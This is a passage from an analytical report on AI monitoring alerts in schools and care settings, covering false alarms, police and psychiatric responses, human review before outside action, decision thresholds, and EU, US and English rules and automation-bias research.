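Gaggle reports that about 0.0036% of the items it scans become incidents that an adult needs to know about, and that it contacts the police in about 0.41% of those. It has also said that it scanned about 10 billion items in a school year. If these figures describe the same year, Gaggle sent schools about 360,000 alerts and called the police about 1,500 times. The police count leaves out cases in which a school received an alert and called the police itself.

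### Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle in November 2023. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed ten months of the district's records for the Associated Press. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in that time. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework.

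The PPV was therefore just over a third. That is much higher than for the fall detectors described earlier, but Gaggle's staff had already reviewed these alerts. If they passed on 3% of flagged items in Lawrence too, the AI had flagged about 40,000 items there, and officials took about one in 100 of them seriously. This estimate is rough because the 3% covers all of Gaggle's customers in a different period.

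An alert labelled a non-issue may still have been correct, because officials might use the label for a pupil who was distressed but already getting help. Nor can anyone tell from the records how many pupils in danger the software missed.

Officials called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had apparently detected nudity in their work. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, so only pupils with their own copies could show that the alert was false. Gaggle also flagged Natasha Torkzaban, a pupil who was editing a friend's college essay, because the essay contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

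Torkzaban and eight other current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025. They argue that searching everyone's files without suspicion violates their constitutional rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. They also claim that Gaggle often intercepted messages in which pupils asked for help with their mental health, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. If so, the software sometimes delayed the contact with a trusted adult that it was supposed to bring about. The district denies violating pupils' rights, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

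The district switched from Gaggle to ManagedMethods when its Gaggle contract ended in summer 2025. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software* (2025) gives the price of ManagedMethods as $14,700 for the school year, a saving of about $38,700. A district team began managing the alerts.

The district argued that switching suppliers should end the case. In April 2026, federal judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed because the district had not otherwise changed what it did, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. The main claims against the district therefore continue. Vratil removed the school board and two school administrators from the case. She also ruled that pupils who have graduated can no longer ask the court to stop the monitoring, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge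 finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

That summer, she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees because it had mishandled their requests for records about the switch. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

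### When schools tell parents

Schools usually decide whether to tell a pupil's family about an alert. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, reported receiving three or four Gaggle alerts a month, and told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of the cases. Over a year, the district received alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of its enrolment. At one arts school, about one in four pupils were the subject of an alert.

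The counsellor said that families often do not know their child is struggling and that the call makes it possible to get help. But a call can reveal something the pupil had good reason to hide. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate for LGBTQ+ people told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because of this risk. The alert may well have been right about the self-harm, so a more accurate system would not necessarily have protected the pupil.

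A school could tell parents that their child needs support without showing them the text that triggered the alert, but not if parents had direct access to alerts. Jackie Starke, a technology director in New Franklin, Missouri, was wary of a product that offers parents this access. "Sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue," she said in The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

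The same article reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, in which 18% of LGBTQ+ pupils said monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. In addition, 55% of LGBTQ+ pupils and 41% of other pupils said they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity. Several pupils may have been describing the same case, so these percentages do not measure how often pupils are outed or get into trouble.

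Even a false alert leaves a record that others may read. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, including poems, essays and conversations with chatbots. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender identity. Gaggle had stored the screenshots at links that needed no password, so that staff could open an urgent alert on their phones at night. It now requires a login after 72 hours, but until then it still puts a quick response ahead of privacy.

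### False alerts that brought the police

Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a *New York Times* account of a police visit to a house in Fairfield County, Connecticut, after monitoring software flagged a 17-year-old girl as at urgent risk of self-harm. The landline rang at around midnight, but her parents did not reach it in time. Fifteen minutes later, three officers arrived and asked to see her. Within a few minutes, they concluded that it was a false alarm, because the flagged words came from a poem she had written years earlier. The visit left her profoundly shaken.

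Her parents could probably have cleared up the mistake by phone if they had answered. But if she had taken an overdose, even fifteen minutes might have been too long to wait. A rule that sends police after a missed call needs to require strong evidence for the alert, because a family asleep at midnight will often miss the call.

A false alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland brought police even though reviewers had caught the mistake. The school's cameras use software from a company called Omnilert to look for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a pupil who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what followed:

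| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The officers drew their guns on Allen. The reviewers had cancelled the alert, which fifteen people had received by text message, but the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The principal had opened the video and enlarged the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education investigated and found that doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

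The review took two minutes and reached the right answer, but it did not stop the police response because someone outside the review could still call the police. The district said it had sent the alert to other staff only for their awareness. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app, where everyone would see the same information. The district could also wait for a reviewer to confirm an alert before sending it to other staff.

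Omnilert had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023. The reviewers screened them, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police stopped him. His grandfather believes racial bias played a part, though the inspector general found none in the software.

### Real messages and harsh responses

In some cases the pupil had written what the software flagged, and the harm came from how adults responded. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would "kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house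 arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

The alert correctly detected that she had written violent words, but it was a false warning of violence if, as her mother says, the context showed that she was joking. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the incident had been "treated as a teachable moment".

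In 2023, Tennessee began requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. Under such a law, staff can still review whether a message is a threat, but if they decide it is, they must report it, even if they think an attack is unlikely or that calling the police would do more harm than good.

Other companies report directly to the authorities. Lurye also describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, and the company told the FBI before her teachers had a chance to explain that she was joking. Police arrested her at school within hours.

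Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and that these had led to 72 cases of involuntary psychiatric examination, or about one alert in seven. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have people examined against their will if they may harm themselves or others.

The 500 alerts were probably the more serious ones, because Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, and Vancouver, with about a fifth as many, had alerts about 2,200 pupils in one year. Nobody has published what the examinations found, so the 72 cases may include pupils whose lives the alerts saved and pupils who were never in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, said that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

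*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) suggests that involuntary hospitalisation can do serious harm in borderline cases. It studied people brought to emergency departments for evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Which doctor a patient saw was close to random, and some doctors hospitalised people more readily than others, so the study could estimate the effect of hospitalisation on patients about whom doctors would have disagreed.

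For these patients, hospitalisation raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%, and the chance of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. It also reduced their employment and earnings, which may partly explain these increases.

The findings by Emanuel and colleagues are preliminary, and their study did not look at pupils flagged by software. It also does not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise. But the study found harm in borderline cases, and an ambiguous sentence in a school document seems likely to produce such cases. A school that is unsure about an alert therefore cannot assume that sending the pupil for involuntary care is the safe choice.

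### The case for early contact

Tracy Clements, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, had been trying an early version of monitoring software for only weeks when it alerted her that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the pupil's home, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements, who had not expected the software to help, told The Pitch that because "kids are more honest with Google", the software found pupils before their behaviour changed, including some who were good at hiding their distress.

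That alert led to outside action without the police. A school counsellor could judge the situation when she arrived and arrange help. If the alert had been false, the family would have had an awkward visit.

Other school staff describe similar benefits. Officials in Lawrence said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member there defended the monitoring as a trade-off "for the greater good". In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been trafficked used Gaggle to ask staff for help, knowing someone would read the message. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said even less serious alerts let her meet pupils she did not know. A principal in the same district called in one pupil over a mildly violent short story. The pupil was glad the school was being careful but thought it was "a bit much".

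Suppliers claim much larger benefits. Gaggle says its alerts helped save the lives of 1,408 pupils who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2020–21 school year. Most people who plan or attempt suicide do not die, so the number of deaths prevented must be much lower than 1,408, even if every alert was correct.

GoGuardian, whose software Neosho uses, says youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use it, but those counties may differ from others in many other ways, such as mental health spending. The company also credits the software with a fall in pupil suicides in Neosho from an average of two a year to none in four years. At the earlier rate, about eight pupils would have died in that time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But districts tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period. Neosho had also set up a community mental health programme, and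 Clements herself does not give the software all the credit.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, said that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

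The counsellors' accounts are good evidence that some alerts identify pupils who need help. They are compatible with the Lawrence figures, since a system can find dozens of pupils in danger even if most of its alerts are false. In the strongest accounts, a counsellor or teacher responded in person, so they are much better evidence for early contact by school staff than for sending the police.

### Asking the person before calling for help

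Some watches and phones can call emergency services automatically when they detect a hard fall or a car crash. They first sound a warning and start a countdown, giving the user, who knows best whether there is an emergency, time to cancel the call.

If the wearer does nothing, the call goes ahead, because an unconscious person cannot ask for help. If the wearer simply misses the warning, the device may call an ambulance to a false alarm. A longer countdown would prevent some of these calls but delay help for someone who is badly hurt. The Neo Care listening device described earlier used a similar check, and it sometimes rang a carer because it failed to recognise a resident's reply that all was well.

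*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that uses a different version of this check for signs of self-harm, abuse or violence. The software screens everything a pupil types to the chatbot. If it detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether its interpretation is correct. A pupil who says yes then selects what is happening from a list. If the problem is severe, the chatbot asks questions to measure the risk, gives a crisis line number and helps the pupil write a safety plan. At the same time, the system texts and emails school staff the information it has collected.

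If the pupil denies thinking about suicide, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours to check whether the alert was false. Pupils may hide suicidal thoughts, especially if they expect the school to tell their parents. But 24 hours is a long time to wait if the pupil is in immediate danger.

Asking the pupil first would probably have prevented the midnight visit in Connecticut, since the girl could have explained that the words came from an old poem. It also lets pupils know that the software has flagged something before an adult confronts them. But pupils can also learn what triggers the question and avoid it. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils were already finding ways around Gaggle once they knew it was flagging them.

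### What incident records leave out

Incident records describe harms but usually omit the total number of alerts. The Tennessee arrest shows that an alert can lead to a child being held in a cell, but not how often this happens. Even Gaggle's figures on police contact do not show how many of those calls were about false alerts.

Incident databases have the same problem. *Incident 1213* (2025) in the AI Incident Database covers everything that went wrong with Gaggle in Lawrence, based on one *Washington Post* article. Another entry covers only the arrest of a 15-year-old in Florida after a Gaggle alert. Counting entries would therefore give one arrest the same weight as a whole district's false alerts. The Lawrence entry is also dated 1 August 2025, the day of the lawsuit, although the events took place in 2023 and 2024, so a chart of incidents by year would count them in 2025.

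Harms are more likely than successes to become public. A family whose daughter was arrested may sue or talk to a reporter. A pupil whose counsellor stepped in early will probably want to keep it private, and the school has a duty to protect that privacy. News reports may therefore make monitoring look worse than it is.

Some harms go unreported. A pupil whose family learned from an alert that he was gay may not want to tell anyone else. After Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. She told reporters, "I was too scared to be curious." A count of false alerts would miss this harm because no alert was involved.

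Better figures exist, but suppliers and schools rarely publish them. Lurye could calculate how many alerts in Lawrence were non-issues only because officials had recorded their decisions and released the data after a public records request. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, asked a Texas school district for information about how it monitors pupils. The district refused, saying that releasing its lists of monitored keywords and websites would threaten its network security. The institute has sued to obtain the lists.

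## Reasons and rules for human review before outside action

Human review can catch mistakes like the Connecticut poem and the Maryland bag of crisps before anyone outside gets involved. The case for review rests on four premises, none of which holds everywhere. Most alerts are false, outside action can do harm and is hard to undo, a person nearby can get information the model lacks, and someone must be accountable for the decision. Together, these premises strongly support review before a police visit, but only weakly support it before an ambulance call for someone who does not respond.

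### How far the four premises hold

Most alerts about rare events are false, but alerts about common events can be mostly true, as with the hospital bed-exit sensor described earlier. A large share of false alerts is not enough to justify a review. If the response is a carer looking into a bedroom, for example, reviewing the alert first could take as long as responding.

The burden of outside action depends on which service responds. NFCC's *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement*, published in August 2026 by the body that represents UK fire chiefs, traces 39,719 false fire alarms in a year to alarm receiving centres, the call centres that handle alerts from telecare and similar devices. That was 45% more than five years earlier. A crew attending a false alarm is unavailable for a real fire. Ambulance calls can be wasteful too, but this is harder to judge. NHS England's *Technology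 enabled care referral guidance* cites an ambulance service audit in which 68% of call-outs ended with the person staying at home, but some of those people may still have needed a paramedic to examine them.

Police visits and disclosures are hard to undo. A family that learns from an alert that their son is gay cannot unlearn it. But a death after a missed overdose is also permanent, so irreversibility is a reason for care both in acting on an alert and in deciding not to.

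A person reviewing an alert can learn more than the software detected if she has a better view or can ask someone what happened. A carer in the room can ask a resident whether he fell or knelt to look under the bed. A reviewer who sees only the silhouette the software analysed may also mistake a thrown blanket for a person. Alerts that predict illness are even harder to check, and a reviewer who expects visible signs could wrongly dismiss a true one.

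Someone should answer for the decision to call in outside services, even if the model is more accurate than any reviewer. A resident whose door the police broke down should be able to ask a named person why it happened. That doesn't require a person to check every alert, because a manager can answer for a rule that sends certain alerts straight to the ambulance service. Review can even hide who is responsible, for example if managers choose a bad threshold and then blame a carer who had 30 seconds and a blurred picture.

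### When an uncertain alert justifies action

Let p be the probability that an alert is true, C the cost of acting on a false alert, and L the loss avoided by acting on a true one. Acting is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, the rule is to act when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The doctors described earlier who recommend surgery at a 10% risk of ovarian cancer follow this rule, with L nine times as large as C.

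The table applies the rule to three responses. The values are invented, and the unit is the cost of one needless room check.

| Response | C | L | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carer checks the room | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Staff call an ambulance | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Staff call the police | 100 | 50 | 67% |

In the hypothetical 50-room home with one real event a day, 13% of alerts are true. That rate easily justifies checking the room, but not calling an ambulance or the police.

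L is the extra benefit of a response over the next best one. Calling the police has a low L here because a carer can reach the resident sooner. If someone lives alone and only the police can get in, L might be 1,000. The threshold would then drop to 9%, so an alert with a 13% chance of being true would justify the call.

People will disagree about these values, partly because false alerts and missed emergencies affect different people. If a monitoring company passes every alert to the fire service, the fire crew does most of the extra work caused by false ones. If the company holds back an alert and a client dies, it may be sued. The company is therefore likely to set a lower threshold for calling than would be best for the public.

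The rule also treats each alert separately, but in practice C rises with the number of alerts because of lost staff time and alert fatigue. The PPV is an average, so staff should not assume that every alert has a 13% chance of being true. A 3 a.m. alert about a resident who often falls may be far more likely to be true than an alert at cleaning time.

### Review as a second test

Human review works like a second test given only to people whose first test was positive. The hypothetical care home gets 0.9 true alerts and about 6 false ones a day. Suppose a reviewer forwards 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.

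| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| False alerts a day | 6 | 0.6 |
| PPV | 13% | 59% |
| Real events detected | 90% | 85.5% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The reviewer is 9.5 times as likely to pass on a true alert as a false one, so passing review raises the odds that an alert is true from 0.15 to about 1.43, a probability of 59%. By the earlier table, that is high enough to call an ambulance but not the police.

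The reviewer stops 5.4 false alerts a day and wrongly stops one true alert about every 22 days, or 120 false alerts for each true one. Leaving aside delay and the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if missing a true event is less than 120 times as bad as responding to a false alert. In the earlier table, missing a true event is five times as bad for an ambulance call and 200 times as bad for a room check. Staff should therefore review an alert before calling an ambulance, but go to the room without reviewing it first.

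These benefits depend on how accurately the reviewer judges alerts. If she forwarded 80% of false alerts instead of 10%, the PPV would rise only from 13% to 15%, and she would still wrongly stop the same number of true alerts. A reviewer who forwards every alert leaves the PPV at 13%.

Even a good reviewer may not be enough when events are very rare. If the home had one real event a month, it would get 0.9 true alerts and about 180 false ones. Review would still leave 18 false alerts, and the PPV would be under 5%. A home in that position needs a more specific system before it adds reviewers.

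A second reviewer helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. In the home with one event a day, a second reviewer with the same pass rates and independent errors would raise the PPV to 93%, which is high enough to call the police, but detection would fall to 81%. Two people who watch the same blurred clip will often make the same mistake, so the gain would probably be smaller. A second reviewer would help more if one reviewer watched the clip and the other went to the room.

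### When acting first is better

A review delays help for every person whose alert is true. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the person's condition could get worse. The next table compares two kinds of emergency, using 100 alerts, of which 13 are true. In both cases, the reviewer is the same as before and takes five minutes, and a needless ambulance call costs 20 units.

| | Minor fall | Possible cardiac arrest |
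|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by an ambulance (L) | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harm from waiting five minutes | 5 | 2,000 |
| Total saved by stopping false calls | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Total lost through delay and wrong dismissals | 130 | 28,000 |

For minor falls, reviewing the alert before calling emergency services is clearly better. For a possible cardiac arrest, calling first is better even though 87% of the alerts are false. Calling first is also better when a carer finds a resident unresponsive, because the carer has already checked the resident in person and a second opinion would only delay the call.

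Delay matters much less for predictions made hours ahead, such as those that Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses reviewed.

Staff can also call for help and review the alert at the same time. One carer rings for an ambulance while another goes to the room, and they cancel the call if the resident is well. A false alert then leads to a cancelled call, which is usually less of a burden than a completed visit. This works only if the cancellation reaches everyone who might act, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

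The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) blames poor call handling and filtering at alarm receiving centres for many false fire alarms. It also describes operators who delayed the response to real fires by closing calls too early or failing to give crews the access codes to buildings. Coroners have linked failures in telecare, including poor call handling, to deaths in fires. False alerts can also cause delays, because a centre cannot communicate with the resident while it handles one, so a real emergency would not get through.

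NFCC recommends linked smoke detectors that send an urgent signal to the centre, where an operator filters it within a fixed time limit. The limit is a sensible compromise because the operator can stop an obvious false alarm but can't hold up a fire engine indefinitely while waiting for an answer.

### Who should check the alert

Asking the person being monitored is often the fastest way to check an alert. Telecare services do this through a speaker in the home. TSA's *TELECARE PROVIDERS / MONITORING CENTRES*, notes for staff who handle 999 calls from these services, explains that users press the button for many reasons, including falls, illness and loneliness. A short conversation can show which reason applies. This works badly for someone with dementia or hearing loss, and someone at risk of suicide may hide that risk. Sometimes the centre receives a "silent call", in which the user cannot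 hear or speak, perhaps because they are too far from the speaker.

Local staff can usually gather the best evidence. They can look at the resident, ask questions and compare her condition with how she was that morning. In the Lancashire homes, they could also watch a recording of the fall. But each check takes a carer away from other work, and most private homes have no carer to send.

Some areas fill this gap with mobile responders. Since 2022, NHS England has asked local health boards to consider sending certified telecare responders to people who fall, where clinically appropriate. It has also suggested that services refer people directly to an urgent community response team instead of ringing 999 first. In Dudley, ambulance call-outs for injured fallers dropped by 85%. This figure does not show how the patients fared, so a council that copies the scheme should also check how long people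 waited for a responder and how many later needed hospital treatment.

A remote centre can cover many homes day and night, but its staff need evidence to review alerts. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses had that evidence, but the South Australian operators did not. Training and quality also vary. According to NFCC, fewer than two thirds of UK telecare alarm receiving centres are certified under the sector's main quality scheme, which is voluntary.

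Automatic escalation contacts someone else if nobody answers within a set time. It protects people who cannot speak, but silence is strong evidence of an emergency only if people usually answer false alerts. Suppose 80% of people in a real emergency do not answer. If 30% of people with a false alert fail to answer because they are asleep or out, silence raises the probability of an emergency from 13% to 29%. If only 2% fail to answer, the probability rises to 86%.

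An unanswered call at midnight is therefore weaker evidence of an emergency than one at noon, as the Connecticut case showed. A service could measure this by recording how often people with false alerts fail to answer at different times of day. It could then ring a neighbour or send a responder at hours when they often don't answer, and call an ambulance sooner at hours when they usually do. For a possible cardiac arrest, even weak evidence would justify calling an ambulance.

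These designs work well in sequence. A device in a private home could ask the user first, then connect the user to a remote centre, then send a responder or an ambulance. Each step needs a time limit, and the total delay should be one the user could safely bear. With three two-minute checks, nobody might set out for six minutes.

### When the reviewer may be the suspect

Local review can fail badly when the alert is about abuse. If a camera flags a carer for handling a resident roughly, the nearest person with a phone may be that carer, who could close the alert as false. Colleagues might also close it out of loyalty or fear, or might warn the carer. In a private home, the alert may go to the relative who is causing the harm.

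Sending every abuse alert straight to the police would expose carers to false accusations, which can damage their reputations and livelihoods. Software can misclassify ordinary care as violence, as staff found in South Australia. Abuse alerts therefore need review first, by someone independent of the people in the recording.

It helps to separate protecting the resident from investigating the incident. If the resident may be in danger, someone nearby must go to the room at once. This should be a carer who was not in the room when the alert went out. A manager from another site or a safeguarding specialist can then review the recording and decide whether to contact the authorities. The system should save the recording where staff on the shift cannot delete it. If the only carer on duty is the suspect, the alert must go outside the home immediately, even if the evidence is weak.

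An independent reviewer may still have to watch intimate care to decide whether it was abusive. Dementia Australia opposes broad video surveillance in care homes and wants any use of it to be targeted and proportionate. It also cites a warning from the Australian Law Reform Commission that surveillance may be a restrictive practice, one that limits a person's rights or freedom. A home could limit the intrusion by letting the reviewer see only the minutes around an alert. That would protect privacy better than a live feed, but the reviewer would miss any abuse the software failed to detect.

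### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

None of the main rules in Europe, the United States or England requires a person to check every monitoring alert before outside action. The EU has binding laws on human involvement in automated decisions, while the American and English documents discussed here are guidance.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override or disregard an output, and stop the system.

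The article therefore lets a reviewer reject an alert but does not generally require anyone to review each alert before acting. It requires a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to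 *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments.

Many fall sensors may not come under Article 14. The high-risk systems in Annex III include those that classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency services. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that a system that warns of an emergency belongs in this category only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send those services. A sensor that texts a carer would probably fall outside it. A device that automatically calls an ambulance is harder to classify, because the ambulance service still decides whether to send a crew. A sensor that counts as a medical device could also be high-risk under the rules for regulated products.

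The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in its summary of the draft that adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In one of the draft's examples, software that flags waiting calls that may be life-threatening is high-risk even though a call handler makes the decision.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* expresses doubt that the Act will do enough to keep reviewers independent. It argues that the Act focuses too much on AI providers and too little on how a system's design and setting cause automation bias. A supplier can warn a night carer not to trust every alert, but she may still not have time to check them. The paper also argues that a duty to make people aware of a bias would be difficult to enforce.

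Article 4 already requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk class. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July 2026 amendments weakened this training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and comes closest to requiring human involvement. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A system that sent the police to a pupil's home without human involvement could well breach it.

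Article 22 still lets an organisation automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises it, or a contract with the person makes it necessary. When the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The intervention can come after the decision, so Article 22 does not always guarantee a review before someone acts on it.

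Article 22 sets stricter limits on decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It has no separate exception for emergencies, so the supplier of a device that calls an ambulance automatically would be wise to get the user's explicit consent in advance. It is debatable whether such a call is a "significant" decision, since a medical crew will assess the user before treating her.

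A token check does not satisfy Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so someone who only passes on alerts does not qualify. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a school that always acted on its software's alerts might be unable to claim that its staff made the decisions.

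The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions but kept stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

### American guidance on decision support and alarms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains which software for health professionals does not count as a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

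In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. It can therefore treat otherwise similar software differently depending on how urgent the decision is. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

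In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give two examples of regulated devices, software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional, and software that uses signals from wearable sensors to detect a heart attack. An activity monitor is not a medical device if its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose, so some sensors in care homes may not be subject to FDA oversight.

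The guidance is non-binding and does not require hospitals to review alerts before acting. But it shows a weakness in the case for review, because mistakes can be most serious with urgent alerts, which people have the least time to check. A nurse who glances at a sepsis alert and accepts it has taken part in the decision but may not have reviewed the evidence.

Federal guidance on nursing homes focuses more on how alarms affect residents. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) tells inspectors that a position-change alarm, which alerts staff when a resident moves, can be a physical restraint if the resident is afraid to move in case it goes off. CMS's definition of these alarms includes infrared motion detectors, so it would probably cover many AI bed-exit sensors. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) reissued the guidance in July 2025 with only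 technical changes.

Homes may still use these alarms. *F689 and Position Change Alarms*, a page by the care-home equipment seller Direct Supply, quotes CMS guidance that alarms "should not be the primary or sole intervention to prevent falls". Staff who use them should record how the alarms help them learn a resident's routines. Nursing homes also have a binding duty to supervise residents adequately, which they cannot meet by installing an alarm and waiting for it to sound. Neither the guidance nor this duty directs staff to review an alert before calling for outside help.

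### England's telecare guidelines

On 8 October 2026, England's Department of Health and Social Care published guidelines for councils and other organisations that buy telecare. *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026) covers personal alarms for people living in the community, and the department's companion document covers sheltered and supported housing. Both set out requirements for reliable connections, data protection, supplier checks and access to performance data.

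The guidelines do not create a legal duty to review alerts. *Alarms* (Kinnock, 2026), a minister's written answer to parliament in June, described the planned guidance as non-statutory. Councils can still make their own requirements binding by writing them into contracts. For example, a council could require a call centre to speak to the user within a set time before ringing 999, except for fire alarms. It could also use its access to performance data to ask how many alerts were false, how many the centre passed to emergency services and how long people waited for help.

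## Studies of how well human reviewers judge alerts

The earlier calculations assumed a reviewer who passes on 95% of true alerts and only 10% of false ones. Real reviewers can do worse, either by accepting a false alert because a machine raised it (automation bias) or by dismissing a true one because nearly every alert before it was false. Hardly anyone has measured these errors in care homes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of clinicians judging diagnostic advice, people searching images for rare targets and social workers using risk scores.

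### Accepting wrong advice

Training does not reliably protect reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered suggestions.

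The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong suggestions was probably larger.

Experience helps human reviewers judge AI output, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar but smaller gap among clinicians diagnosing autism.

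| Reviewers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Part of such a gap can arise because the AI is wrong more often on harder cases. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem by comparing the same people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students.

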